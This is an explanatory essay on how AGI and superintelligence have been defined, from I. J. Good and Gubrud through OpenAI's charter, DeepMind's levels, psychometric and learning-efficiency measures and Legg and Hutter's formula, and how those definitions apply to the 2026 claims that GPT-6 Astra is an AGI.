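# What "safe AGI" and "superintelligence" mean, and why the terms keep changing

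## Where the words came from and what a clear definition must do

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. Superintelligence, also called artificial superintelligence (ASI), is AI that far exceeds people in virtually all domains. Several leading AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, say they intend to build AGI safely. Both terms are older than these companies, and people have never agreed on exactly what either one means.

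Suppose a company announces that it will build a safe AGI. To judge whether it has built an AGI, an outsider has to know which people the machine must match, at which tasks, and how closely. "Safe" means roughly that the chance of serious harm is acceptably low, so the outsider also has to know which harms count, over what period, and to whom the risk must be acceptable. If the company never specifies these things, it can declare success whenever it likes, and nobody can show that it has failed.

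Something close to this happened in September 2026. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of chip maker NVIDIA, said AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

### From "ultraintelligent machine" to "AGI"

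The statistician I. J. Good wrote the oldest definition that still shapes the debate. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he described a machine that could far outdo "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This is more specific than many later definitions because it compares the machine with the cleverest people, covers all intellectual tasks and requires a wide margin. Good argued that, since designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, and its successor could design a better one still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". Chalmers credits Good with the basic argument in *The Singularity*, a philosophical study of the idea.

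Good made safety a condition from the start. In a passage that Vinge's *Technological Singularity* quotes at length, he wrote that such a machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one by the end of the twentieth century. Nobody did, and his definition is strict enough to make that clear.

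The term "artificial general intelligence" appeared in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Gubrud (1997) feared that self-replicating factories and fully automated armies would set off an arms race between evenly matched powers. He defined advanced artificial general intelligence as systems that are at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can stand in for a human mind in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". His examples were running a mine or a factory, piloting an airplane, analysing intelligence data and planning a battle. The systems did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain. Gubrud added that reproducing human intelligence would probably mean surpassing human capability, because a machine does not tire and its owners can copy it without twenty years of schooling. On that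 view, the gap between AGI and superintelligence is narrow from the start.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel spread the term without knowing of the paper. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, he recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond, under the working title "Real AI". He told the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013) that he thought this title too provocative, since "narrow" AI, built for a single kind of task, is also real AI. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel remembers the book coming out in 2005, while IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* dates the term's popularisation to 2007.

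The alternative term "strong AI" was already in use, but Goertzel and Pennachin disliked it because its opposite is "weak AI", an odd label for the chess computer Deep Blue, and because the philosopher John Searle had used it for a thesis about whether machines can have minds. The word "general" also appealed because it recalled the g factor, the general ability that psychologists try to measure with IQ tests.

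Researchers used "AGI" to identify their movement before anyone used it as a measure. In the 1990s, when AI research had lost funding and confidence, anyone who talked of building thinking machines was seen as "a nutcase", Goertzel told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. The people who adopted the term wanted to set themselves apart from narrow work, and a loose description was enough for that. Sun's *agi (disambiguation)* quotes Goertzel's own description, which covers systems with "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" that can solve varied problems, including kinds unknown when they were built. It doesn't compare these systems with people. Goertzel acknowledged that the name was imperfect, because no real system will ever be totally general and nobody has a fully clear idea of what intelligence is.

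The term "superintelligence" is common today largely because of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who used it for intellects that greatly exceed human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The quality that Good had called docility was later given other names, such as "Friendly AI".

### Vague words and ambiguous words

"Tall" is a vague word. A man of two metres is tall and a man of one and a half is not, but no exact height separates tall from not tall, and measuring more precisely would not reveal one. "Bank" is an ambiguous word. It can mean the side of a river or a place that keeps money, and each meaning is clear enough by itself. To use a vague word strictly, people have to agree on a line, but with an ambiguous word they first have to say which meaning they intend, because measuring is useless until they do.

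"AGI" is vague because "a wide range of tasks" has no natural boundary. It is also ambiguous because speakers use it for different things. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who now say "AGI" mean superintelligence, while others are really asking whether a machine is conscious. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the US Marine Corps University, equates AGI with superintelligence in the phrase "superintelligence, or artificial general intelligence (AGI)". "Superintelligence" has also recently gained a second meaning. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that a US executive order now defines "Super Intelligence" as anything that federal law already counts as AI.

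This is how two people can agree about everything existing machines can do and still disagree about whether AGI arrived years ago or is far off.

### Tests, comparisons and lines

An operational definition names the test or observation that decides whether a word applies. For example, defining "feverish" as having a body temperature of 38 °C or more lets two nurses check a patient separately and agree, instead of relying on opinion. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test" for AI. As Sun recounts, it would measure progress toward human-level AI by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines can do acceptably. People still have to judge what is acceptable, but they can argue about particular jobs instead of the nature of intelligence.

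But a test is only a proxy for what people care about, and it can become a poor one. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of 101 definitions of advanced AI, gives an example from export control. In the 1990s the United States restricted the export of "high-performance computers" and initially set the threshold at 195 million theoretical operations per second. Chips improved so quickly that officials had to change the number six times within a decade, and the controls still grew steadily less effective. The threshold was clear, but it no longer identified the machines that worried the government. Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, raised a related complaint about ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that its designer offers as a measure of flexible reasoning. In *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, he told Science News that nothing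 about the puzzles is general, calling them "so specific and weird."

Most definitions of AGI also compare the machine with a group of people, called the reference group. The winner of a school race is fast among pupils but slow among Olympic finalists, so calling a runner fast means little without naming the group. Sun makes the same point about news stories that define AGI as AI "better than humans at cognitive tasks", which could mean better than some humans or all of them. METR's *AGI*, a short survey by an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes a Google DeepMind scale that begins with unskilled people and ends with a system that outperforms every skilled person. METR uses the word only for AI that can take over nearly all non-physical work and do it as well as an expert, even on complicated projects that last for months. The choice of group matters because a typical adult knows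 little law, so a machine could match that adult at every task on a list and still be unable to do a lawyer's job.

Anyone defining AGI also has to decide whether to draw a line at all. Many countries treat people as adults from their eighteenth birthday, although growing up is gradual. Lawmakers chose that threshold because a polling clerk needs a yes or a no. Water's boiling point, by contrast, marks a real change. Goertzel sees the threshold for AGI as more like the birthday. "The human level is an arbitrary point," he told Musser. Sun agrees that AGI is unlike a nuclear weapon, which a country either has or lacks, and expects it to arrive in fits and starts.

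Good's argument is the best reason to think that a threshold in AI could mark a real change in the world. If machines that can design better machines than people can would set off an explosion of further improvement, the change would come when they gain that skill. But a system might be good at designing machines and poor at much else, so the important threshold might not be the one labelled "AGI".

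A pupil with top marks in mathematics and a fail in French averages about a C, which describes the pupil's work in neither subject. AI systems tend to be similarly uneven, or "jagged", performing far above human level on some tasks and below it on others. Science News reported that in early 2025 models could answer doctoral-level science questions and then miscount the letter r in "strawberry". Gubrud partly anticipated this in 1997, when he wrote that AI would probably take "varied and unexpected forms" and bypass human equivalence altogether.

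Jagged abilities make any definition with a single threshold hard to apply. Suppose a system beats the best experts on ninety out of a hundred tasks and loses to a child on the other ten. People who accept all hundred results can still disagree about whether the system is AGI. If AGI means human level at all tasks, it doesn't qualify. If AGI means human level at most tasks, it more than qualifies. If AGI means human level on average, the answer depends on how much weight each task gets, and someone who cares about the ten failed tasks will weight them differently from someone selling the system for the other ninety.

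### The separating case

New terms for advanced AI appear often, and it is not always obvious whether a new one means anything new. A simple test is to try to describe a system that clearly falls under one term and clearly does not fall under the other. If you can, that system is a separating case, and the terms differ in meaning. The system has to be possible, but it does not have to exist.

Being superhuman at some task and being general are different properties, and neither implies the other. A chess engine such as Deep Blue plays better than almost anyone alive but can do nothing else, so it is superhuman without being general. That example alone doesn't rule out that "general" is just the narrower term, as "square" is narrower than "rectangle". Musser gives an example of the reverse. The first large language models, the systems behind chatbots, were barely articulate but still general,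 because people could put almost any kind of request to them. A claim about how good a system is therefore leaves open how broad it is. Goertzel had made the same distinction formally at a conference on AGI, with one measure for the generality of an intelligence and another for its degree.

The chess engine is the more secure of the two cases, because nobody thinks it is general. Researchers dispute whether early language models were, and some deny that even today's models deserve the "G". Joscha Bach, another of the field's pioneers, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do while having read far less. So a case that separates two terms has to clearly fit one and clearly not fit the other; a borderline case only moves the argument to a different word. The test also doesn't show whether the difference matters in practice, since two terms with different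 meanings may still come to apply to the same systems within weeks of each other.

### What a vague word is still good for

Some critics would drop the term "AGI" altogether. In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) call it "a vague signifier" for a technology that will somehow bring endless abundance, and they argue that its definitions shift mainly to suit the finances of the people who say they are building it. The objection about money is serious, but vagueness alone does not make a word meaningless. "Tall" is vague, and people still find it useful. A pocket calculator is not an AGI on any definition in use, and a machine that could take over every job on Gubrud's list would be one on nearly all of them. A word with clear cases at both ends means something, however wide the grey area between them. Sun, who concludes that AGI is more a worldview than a technology, still expects to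 keep using the term as shorthand. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* treats the charge that a term is "too vague" as a reason to clarify it, after which people can refine it or discover that it cannot be fixed.

How precise a definition must be depends on what it is for. The same review distinguishes definitions for building AI, for studying its effects and for regulating it. Goertzel needed a book title and a name for a community, and a loose phrase worked well for both. A contract that takes effect when AGI arrives, or a law that applies only to AGI, needs a more precise definition because someone will eventually have to rule on a borderline system. In many countries, the courts will read the term in its ordinary sense, which may not be the one experts had in mind. Hanna and Bender's complaint about convenient definitions is strongest when money depends on the ruling, because whoever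 interprets the term then has a reason to keep it vague.

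## Five ways of defining AGI

Researchers and companies have proposed defining AGI in five ways: by the paid work a machine does better than people, its rank among skilled adults, its scores on tests of mental ability, how quickly it learns, or how much reward it would collect across every environment a computer could simulate. Because these criteria differ, a system can be an AGI under one definition and fall well short under another.

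### Work that people pay for

The best-known definition comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Applying it would require listing the work people are paid for, estimating its value, and finding out how much of it machines do better.

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared nine definitions in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023). They credit this one with describing what a system can do rather than how it works, and with using economic value as a measure. The definition also matters to people with no interest in theories of intelligence, because a machine that meets it could take over most jobs.

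But the charter doesn't say whether "most" refers to workers or wages. In an imaginary economy of a hundred workers, sixty carers and cleaners earn 20,000 dollars a year each, and forty programmers and accountants earn 100,000 each. A system that outperforms only the programmers and accountants covers 40% of the workers and 77% of the wages, so it meets the definition if "most" refers to wages but not if it refers to workers.

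Wages for the same work also differ between countries. An hour of office cleaning costs many times more in Zurich than in Dhaka. Counting by world wages therefore gives most of the weight to work in rich countries, and a system could pass while hundreds of millions of farmers and labourers were still better at their jobs than any machine. Unpaid work isn't counted, so a father looking after his child is left out even though a nanny doing the same work is included. It is also unclear whether physical jobs count. Morris and colleagues note that OpenAI closed its robotics research division in 2021 and infer that the company did not mean to include them, but the definition does not exclude physical jobs such as plumbing or nursing.

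The standard may also change as work changes. In 1800 most people in most countries worked on the land. In rich countries machines now do nearly all the ploughing and reaping, far faster than people with hand tools could. If the test counted the jobs of 1800, machines would have passed its economic part long ago without being generally intelligent. The same machines barely count towards the test today, because farm work is now a small part of a rich economy. When machines take over a task, its price tends to fall and people move to work that machines do badly, which then makes up more of what employers pay for. If the list of work keeps changing in this way, machines could improve for a century without ever outperforming people at "most" of it. The charter's definition doesn't say which year's work to count, and the remedy is to add a date, for example by counting only the jobs that people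 held in 2018.

Morris and colleagues also object that some abilities that seem part of intelligence, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, have no clear price, although part of their value may show up in book sales or a good chief executive's career. They add that a system produces economic value only once somebody uses it. A machine that could diagnose patients as well as any doctor would earn nothing where the law reserves diagnosis for doctors. This problem is worse for a profit test, such as the 100 billion dollars that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on, because profit also depends on customers and competitors.

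The words "highly autonomous" have a similar weakness, because the owner partly decides how far a system acts alone. Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale, from no AI at all to an agent that needs no human direction, and they stress that an owner may sensibly choose a lower level than the system could handle. A company could therefore keep its system outside the charter's definition by making an employee approve every step, without changing what the system can do.

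OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* also explains the term as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". An AI adviser that outthinks every expert but only answers questions would meet this definition and not the company's other one, because it isn't highly autonomous. More recently, the term has become somewhat less prominent at OpenAI. After its chief executive, Sam Altman, rewrote the company's principles in 2026, heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) summed up the change as "Less AGI, more power question".

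### Rank among skilled adults

Morris and colleagues define AGI by comparing a system with people rather than by money. They grade the system on performance, which is its rank against people at a given task, and generality, which is the range of tasks at which it reaches that rank.

| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard |
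| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None (this would be ASI) |

Someone at the 90th percentile does better than 90% of the reference group, and someone at the 50th is in the middle. From the second level up, the reference group is adults who have the skill being tested, so it changes from task to task. A system's English writing, for example, is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English.

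The scale is stricter than it looks because it compares a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. Suppose one adult in fifty can read Arabic. A system that reads it badly still beats the forty-nine who can't, which puts it at the 98th percentile of all adults but near the bottom of those who can read it. A "Competent AGI" has to reach the middle of the skilled group at most cognitive tasks, which would mean drafting contracts as well as a typical lawyer, reading scans as well as a typical radiologist and translating as well as a typical translator. No person comes close to that range of skill, yet Morris and colleagues consider this level, the second of five, the best match for many existing definitions of AGI.

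The comparison group is easy to overlook, and even the scale's designers overlooked it. They rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because it makes better pictures than most people can draw, but under their own rule they should have compared it with people who can draw.

The levels are most useful when two people use "AGI" to mean different levels. In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the leading language models were already AGIs because they could discuss many topics and perform many kinds of task in several languages. Morris and colleagues agree that breadth is essential but reply that a model that writes code unreliably has not yet mastered coding, and they classify these models as Emerging AGI. They place OpenAI's definition three levels higher, at Exceptional.

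The scale also accounts for jagged capabilities by rating a system at the minimum level it reaches over most tasks, so a few brilliant results cannot raise its rating. In September 2023 the authors judged that chatbots wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level but were at the Emerging level in most other things, including mathematics and getting facts right, and therefore rated them Emerging overall.

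The scale doesn't come with a list of tasks. Morris and colleagues exclude physical tasks, insist on including the ability to learn new skills and to know when to ask for help, and prefer tasks that people value in real life to tasks that are easy to score. They don't otherwise specify which tasks count or how many a system must pass. They hesitate to set a threshold such as 90%, and expect only that the right share is very high but probably below 100%, since people's abilities are uneven too. They suggest an exam that keeps growing instead of a fixed one. Testers keep looking for tasks that people can typically do and the system can't, and the system reaches the level when its remaining failures are rare and exotic enough to ignore. This is a reasonable way to investigate a system, but two teams could look for failures in different places and reach different verdicts. Until the tasks are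 specified, the levels are only a template for an operational definition.

### Marks on tests of mental ability

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) borrows from psychology to supply the missing tasks. It defines AGI as a system that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", where versatility means breadth and proficiency means depth.

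Hendrycks and colleagues base their tests on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of data on how people's scores on different tests rise and fall together. When people who do well at one kind of puzzle also tend to do well at another, psychologists suspect that both draw on a common ability. Repeating this analysis over many tests gave them a classification with a few broad abilities, each containing many narrow ones. Almost all the major clinical intelligence tests now follow it. Hendrycks and colleagues turn the classification into ten domains worth ten points each, and define an AGI as a system that scores all hundred points.

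| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

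In the first version of the paper, GPT-5 scored a total of 58. The scores are out of date, since OpenAI has released several stronger models, but they show what a jagged profile looks like. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories, such as a user's corrections or the gist of a story.

Unlike the DeepMind levels, this definition comes with questions for testing an AI. Anyone can try the tasks by hand, and because the authors describe abilities instead of issuing a fixed set of test items, people can swap in better tests as they appear. The authors say they are defining human-level AI, not "economy-level AI", so a high score does not directly predict that anyone will lose a job.

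However, the same score can mean different things for a person and a machine. The number of digits someone can repeat after one hearing reveals something about their attention, but any pocket recorder can repeat thousands. Morris and colleagues had already warned that people should check whether psychological tests suit computers before using them in this way. A full score is also an odd description of one adult, since plenty of well-educated people would miss at least one of the sample questions, which cover the shape of the sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, Iran's Guardian Council and the use of contrapposto in ancient sculpture. The equal weights are also a choice, made to prioritize breadth, and they give speed, including reaction time, as many points as reasoning.

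Adding up the points can hide total failure in some domains. Suppose two systems are marked out of 100 in each of the ten domains. The first gets 50 in every domain, and the second gets 100 in five and 0 in the other five. Both have an arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, of 50, because high marks in some domains make up for zeros in others. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten marks multiplied together, is 50 for the first system and 0 for the second, because a single zero makes the whole product zero.

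Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that it shouldn't, because mental abilities depend on each other. Reasoning needs working memory, and learning is of little use to someone who retains nothing. To avoid relying on one kind of average, Fourati uses a whole family of them:

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten marks and p is a number that controls how heavily low marks count. Setting p to 1 gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 the formula approaches the geometric mean, and at −1 it becomes the harmonic mean, which low marks pull down even more. Fourati calculates the average for every p from −1 to 1 and takes the mean of the results. On this measure GPT-5's score drops from 58 to 24, and GPT-4's from 27 to 7.

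The figure of 24 depends on an arbitrary choice. GPT-5 scored zero in memory storage, so its geometric mean should be exactly 0, and for negative p the formula would require dividing by zero. Fourati therefore replaces zeros with a tiny positive number and reports a geometric mean of 16. The argument doesn't determine how tiny that number should be. If it were one point out of a hundred, the geometric mean would be about 39 and the final score about 36. Memory storage accounts for most of the gap between GPT-5's ordinary and geometric means. If GPT-5 had scored 30 there, a case Fourati also considers, its ordinary mean would be 61 and its geometric mean about 55.

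As outside support, Fourati points out that two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2, which is closer to 24 than to 58. This is weak evidence, because percentages on different tests aren't on the same scale.

The choice of average also doesn't affect which systems count as AGI. The threshold is 100, and because no mark can exceed 100, a system reaches it under any of these averages only by getting full marks everywhere. The dispute is about partial scores, and it is a reason to be wary of reading 57 as "more than halfway to AGI".

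### Learning from little

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by the AI researcher François Chollet, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a scope of tasks, taking account of its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. Priors are what the system knows before it starts to learn, experience is the practice and data it then receives, and the difficulty of generalising depends on how far the new task is from both. The definition builds on the difference between a student who understands a subject and one who has memorised the answers to ten thousand exam questions, though both may get the same mark.

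Suppose two programs learn to play a new card game as well as a good club player. One needs fifty games and the other five million. They are equally skilled, but on Chollet's definition the first is far more intelligent. A third program that plays just as well without practice, because its programmers wrote the strategy into it, gets no credit. For the same reason, Deep Blue's strong chess was poor evidence of intelligence.

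ARC Prize, the foundation that runs Chollet's tests, applies this idea in describing AGI as a system that can efficiently acquire new skills outside its training data. In the first two versions of the ARC-AGI test, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so remembering old puzzles should help little. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, uses interactive games, and its results featured in the arguments over GPT-6 Astra.

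The argument for such a definition is that nobody can prepare a system in advance for everything people might ask of it. Morris and colleagues make this point when they require an AGI to be able to learn new skills. They also quote the roboticist and AI researcher Murray Shanahan, who defines an AGI as a system that "can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human". Learning was also GPT-5's worst failure in the psychometric scoring.

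Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, replies that learning and intelligence are separate. Ng imagines a language model that reliably gives correct answers to problems in some field and is then permanently frozen. The model can no longer learn, but it answers as well as before, so Ng sees no reason to call it less intelligent in that field. On this view, Chollet measures how quickly a system acquires skill, which is important but different from having the skill.

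Chollet's definition and the charter's also differ on the frozen model. If it did most paid work better than people, and did so on its own, OpenAI would count it as an AGI but ARC Prize would not. A system like a very bright ten-year-old, able to learn anything quickly but not yet qualified for any job, would meet Chollet's definition but not the charter's.

Fast learning alone is not enough for general intelligence, as another of Ng's examples shows. In one experiment, homing pigeons learned within 15 to 30 days to classify slides of breast tissue for cancer with up to 95% accuracy. The birds started from almost nothing, yet no one thinks they have general intelligence. General intelligence must also depend on the scope of tasks a learner can handle, and Chollet's definition leaves that scope to whoever applies it. When Ben Recht complains that the ARC puzzles are too peculiar to be general,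 he is in effect objecting to the scope that ARC Prize chose.

Efficiency is also hard to measure. AI companies rarely publish a full account of their training data, so outsiders can't tell how much experience a model has had with a given kind of task. Human experience is hard to measure too, because evolution equipped babies with knowledge about objects, faces and space, and nobody knows how to measure that knowledge in the same units as training data. The puzzles avoid this problem by relying only on simple ideas that almost everyone shares, such as shape and number, but this means they test only a small part of what people can learn.

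### Every environment a computer could simulate

Shane Legg, who had suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" to Goertzel, worked with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter on a definition that mentions no people at all. In the informal version that Ng quotes, intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The formal version turns this into a number:

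Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every computable environment μ

The Greek letter π stands for the agent, which is anything that chooses actions based on what it has observed so far. An environment μ is whatever the agent acts in, such as a maze, a game of chess or a stock market. It responds to each action with a new observation and a reward. An environment is computable if a computer program could simulate it. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent would get in that environment, averaged over any chance events, on a scale from 0 to 1. The sign Σ means adding up the results for all the environments, and Υ (upsilon) is the final score.

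The remaining part, 2^(−K(μ)), is the weight that each environment gets. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. A game with short rules has a low K, and a detailed model of a city has a very high one. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that needs a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million.

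For example, suppose there are only three environments, with programs of one, two and three bits, so their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. An agent that gets full reward in the simplest environment and none in the others scores 0.5. An agent that gets no reward in the simplest and full reward in the other two scores only 0.375, although it succeeds in twice as many environments.

There are two reasons for giving simple environments more weight. The first is that there are infinitely many computable environments, and if each had the same positive weight, the sum could be infinite. The weights therefore have to shrink, and since there are only finitely many programs of any given length, nearly all the long ones must get very little weight. The second reason is Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. It is reasonable for an agent to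 expect the world to follow simple patterns, and the weights reflect this.

Without such a preference, no agent could be better than any other. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) recalls the mathematical no-free-lunch results. All learning methods do equally well when averaged over every possible pattern in the data, with each pattern given equal weight, because for every world in which a method's guesses are right, there is another in which they are wrong to the same degree. A method can be good at learning only if some patterns are more likely than others.

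Legg and Hutter's formula captures generality more completely than any percentile or exam does, and it applies equally to people, animals and machines. But nobody can calculate the score. Finding a program that simulates an environment shows only that K is at most that program's length. To find K itself, one has to rule out every shorter program. Some of these may run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell which programs will eventually stop, so there is no general way to rule them all out. Researchers can only estimate the score, for instance by running an agent in a sample of simple environments.

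K also depends on the programming language. A program written in one general-purpose language can run in any other through a translator, so switching languages changes K by at most the translator's length. This change matters little for very complex environments but a lot for simple ones, which carry most of the weight. A 20-bit difference in K changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million, so switching languages can reverse the ranking of two agents.

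Ng objects that the formula fits some systems badly. A program that produces pictures on request has no obvious environment, goal or reward. One can supply them by having a judge rate each picture and treating the rating as the reward, but the result then depends on the judge. The formula also doesn't set the score at which an agent would count as an AGI. The threshold could be a typical person's score, but that would bring back the questions about reference groups that the formula had avoided. Legg later helped write the DeepMind levels, which explicitly compare systems with people.

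### General at which tasks?

Each definition depends on a choice of tasks. OpenAI chooses tasks by their economic value, Hendrycks and colleagues use a theory from psychology, and ARC Prize designs its own puzzles. Majumdar argues that this choice is unavoidable, and that calling a system an AGI without naming the tasks is like calling a town "north" without saying what it is north of.

In a mathematical argument, Majumdar treats AGI as a relation between an agent and four other things: a family of tasks, a distribution of how often each task comes up, a way of scoring performance, and a budget of resources such as time and computing power. To qualify, the agent must satisfy nine conditions. The first is breadth, which means doing well enough on a large enough share of the tasks it encounters. Others include learning within a task, applying what it learned from earlier tasks, coping with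 small changes, and accurately judging its chance of success.

The central theorem is that the same agent can satisfy the conditions under one distribution of tasks and fail them under another. The proof uses any agent that does better at one task than at another, with the pass mark set between its two scores. The agent passes if only the easier task ever comes up and fails if only the harder one does. A world with a single task is an odd place to test generality, but the point also holds in realistic cases. Suppose an AGI must succeed at 90% of the tasks it meets, and a system can do all office work except tasks that take longer than a month. The system qualifies if these long tasks make up 5% of the total, but not if they make up 20%.

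Some of Majumdar's other conclusions go further than the proofs. Majumdar says that "arbitrarily small" changes in the mix of tasks can make a system lose its AGI status, but the proof covers only changes larger than the failure rate that the definition tolerates. In the example, the change would have to replace more than a tenth of the tasks. A system with a comfortable margin can keep its status through smaller changes. Majumdar also shows, under certain assumptions, that no program can decide correctly for every possible agent whether it is an AGI. There can still be good evidence about a particular agent, just as engineers can test a particular piece of software although no program can find every fault in every program.

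The argument also applies to Legg and Hutter's formula, even though the formula includes every computable environment. Its weights set how much each environment counts, and they vary with the programming language. Anyone who uses the formula has to pick a language, and that choice determines which environments count most.

Majumdar concludes that claims of AGI are undefined until someone specifies the tasks, and that forecasts of when AGI will arrive are "category errors". The first conclusion is right but less damaging than it sounds. Speed is also undefined until someone specifies what it is measured against, yet speed limits work because everyone knows they refer to the road. Likewise, if forecasters specify the tasks, the pass mark and the budget, their forecast can turn out true or false. Majumdar accepts this, since the paper calls for people to state these things.

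*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later proposal from Google DeepMind, shows how one might defend a choice of tasks. It draws on psychology and neuroscience to list ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. Testers would give the system tasks it cannot have seen in training, have an independent party check the results, and give people the same tasks under the same conditions.

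The comparison group would be a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Burnell and colleagues chose this group because many of the abilities that matter in real life develop fully only in adulthood, usually with the help of formal education. This group is much easier to beat than the skilled adults of the earlier DeepMind scale. In the Arabic example, the change of group moves the same performance from the bottom of the class to the 98th percentile. Burnell and colleagues also avoid the dispute over averages by reporting ten separate percentiles. A system above the median in all ten would match at least half of the sample in every faculty. They don't set any particular profile as the threshold for AGI.

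Even careful choices about what to measure can differ. Hendrycks and colleagues give speed a tenth of all the points, while Burnell and colleagues measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Burnell and colleagues make social understanding one of their ten faculties. In the psychometric score from Hendrycks and colleagues, understanding what other people think and feel is a fifth of the reasoning domain, as Fourati's breakdown shows, and so is worth 2 points out of 100. A system with no grasp of other people could therefore score 98 on that measure, despite having a large gap in its profile under Burnell and colleagues' framework.

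Evidence could help settle such a disagreement. Burnell and colleagues predict that a system with a serious weakness in any of their ten faculties will probably fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. If systems with poor social cognition handled negotiations, teaching and care work well, researchers would have reason to drop that faculty from the list or give it less weight. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that most of this work remains to be done.

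## How the definitions judged one model, GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Within days, OpenAI's president came close to calling the model an AGI, the head of Nvidia agreed, and two Australian researchers objected. They all had much the same test scores. The release makes it possible to check whether the five kinds of definition give the same answer for one model.

### Who said what

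Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told journalists at a briefing that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026). He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a news report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026).

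Jensen Huang then wrote on social media that "AGI has arrived". Nvidia, his company, had an obvious interest in the claim, since OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). It was his second such announcement of the year. In the first, he cited the popularity of AI agents, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. None of the five definitions counts popularity as evidence, and if AGI had already arrived by that first announcement, Astra can't have brought it.

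Shortly before Brockman spoke, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a podcast that AGI was a "very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. He said declaring AGI would have no significance, though he thought it was "sort of" here, or at least close. Both men put current models at or near AGI, but Altman saw less reason than Brockman to announce it.

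Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told the magazine he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities. He said he would eat his hat if nobody found "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do" that Astra fails at. Anyone can test this, but a single trivial failure would refute the claim that Astra is an AGI only under definitions that require it to match every human ability. Morris and colleagues, whose definition requires only most cognitive tasks, could accept such a failure.

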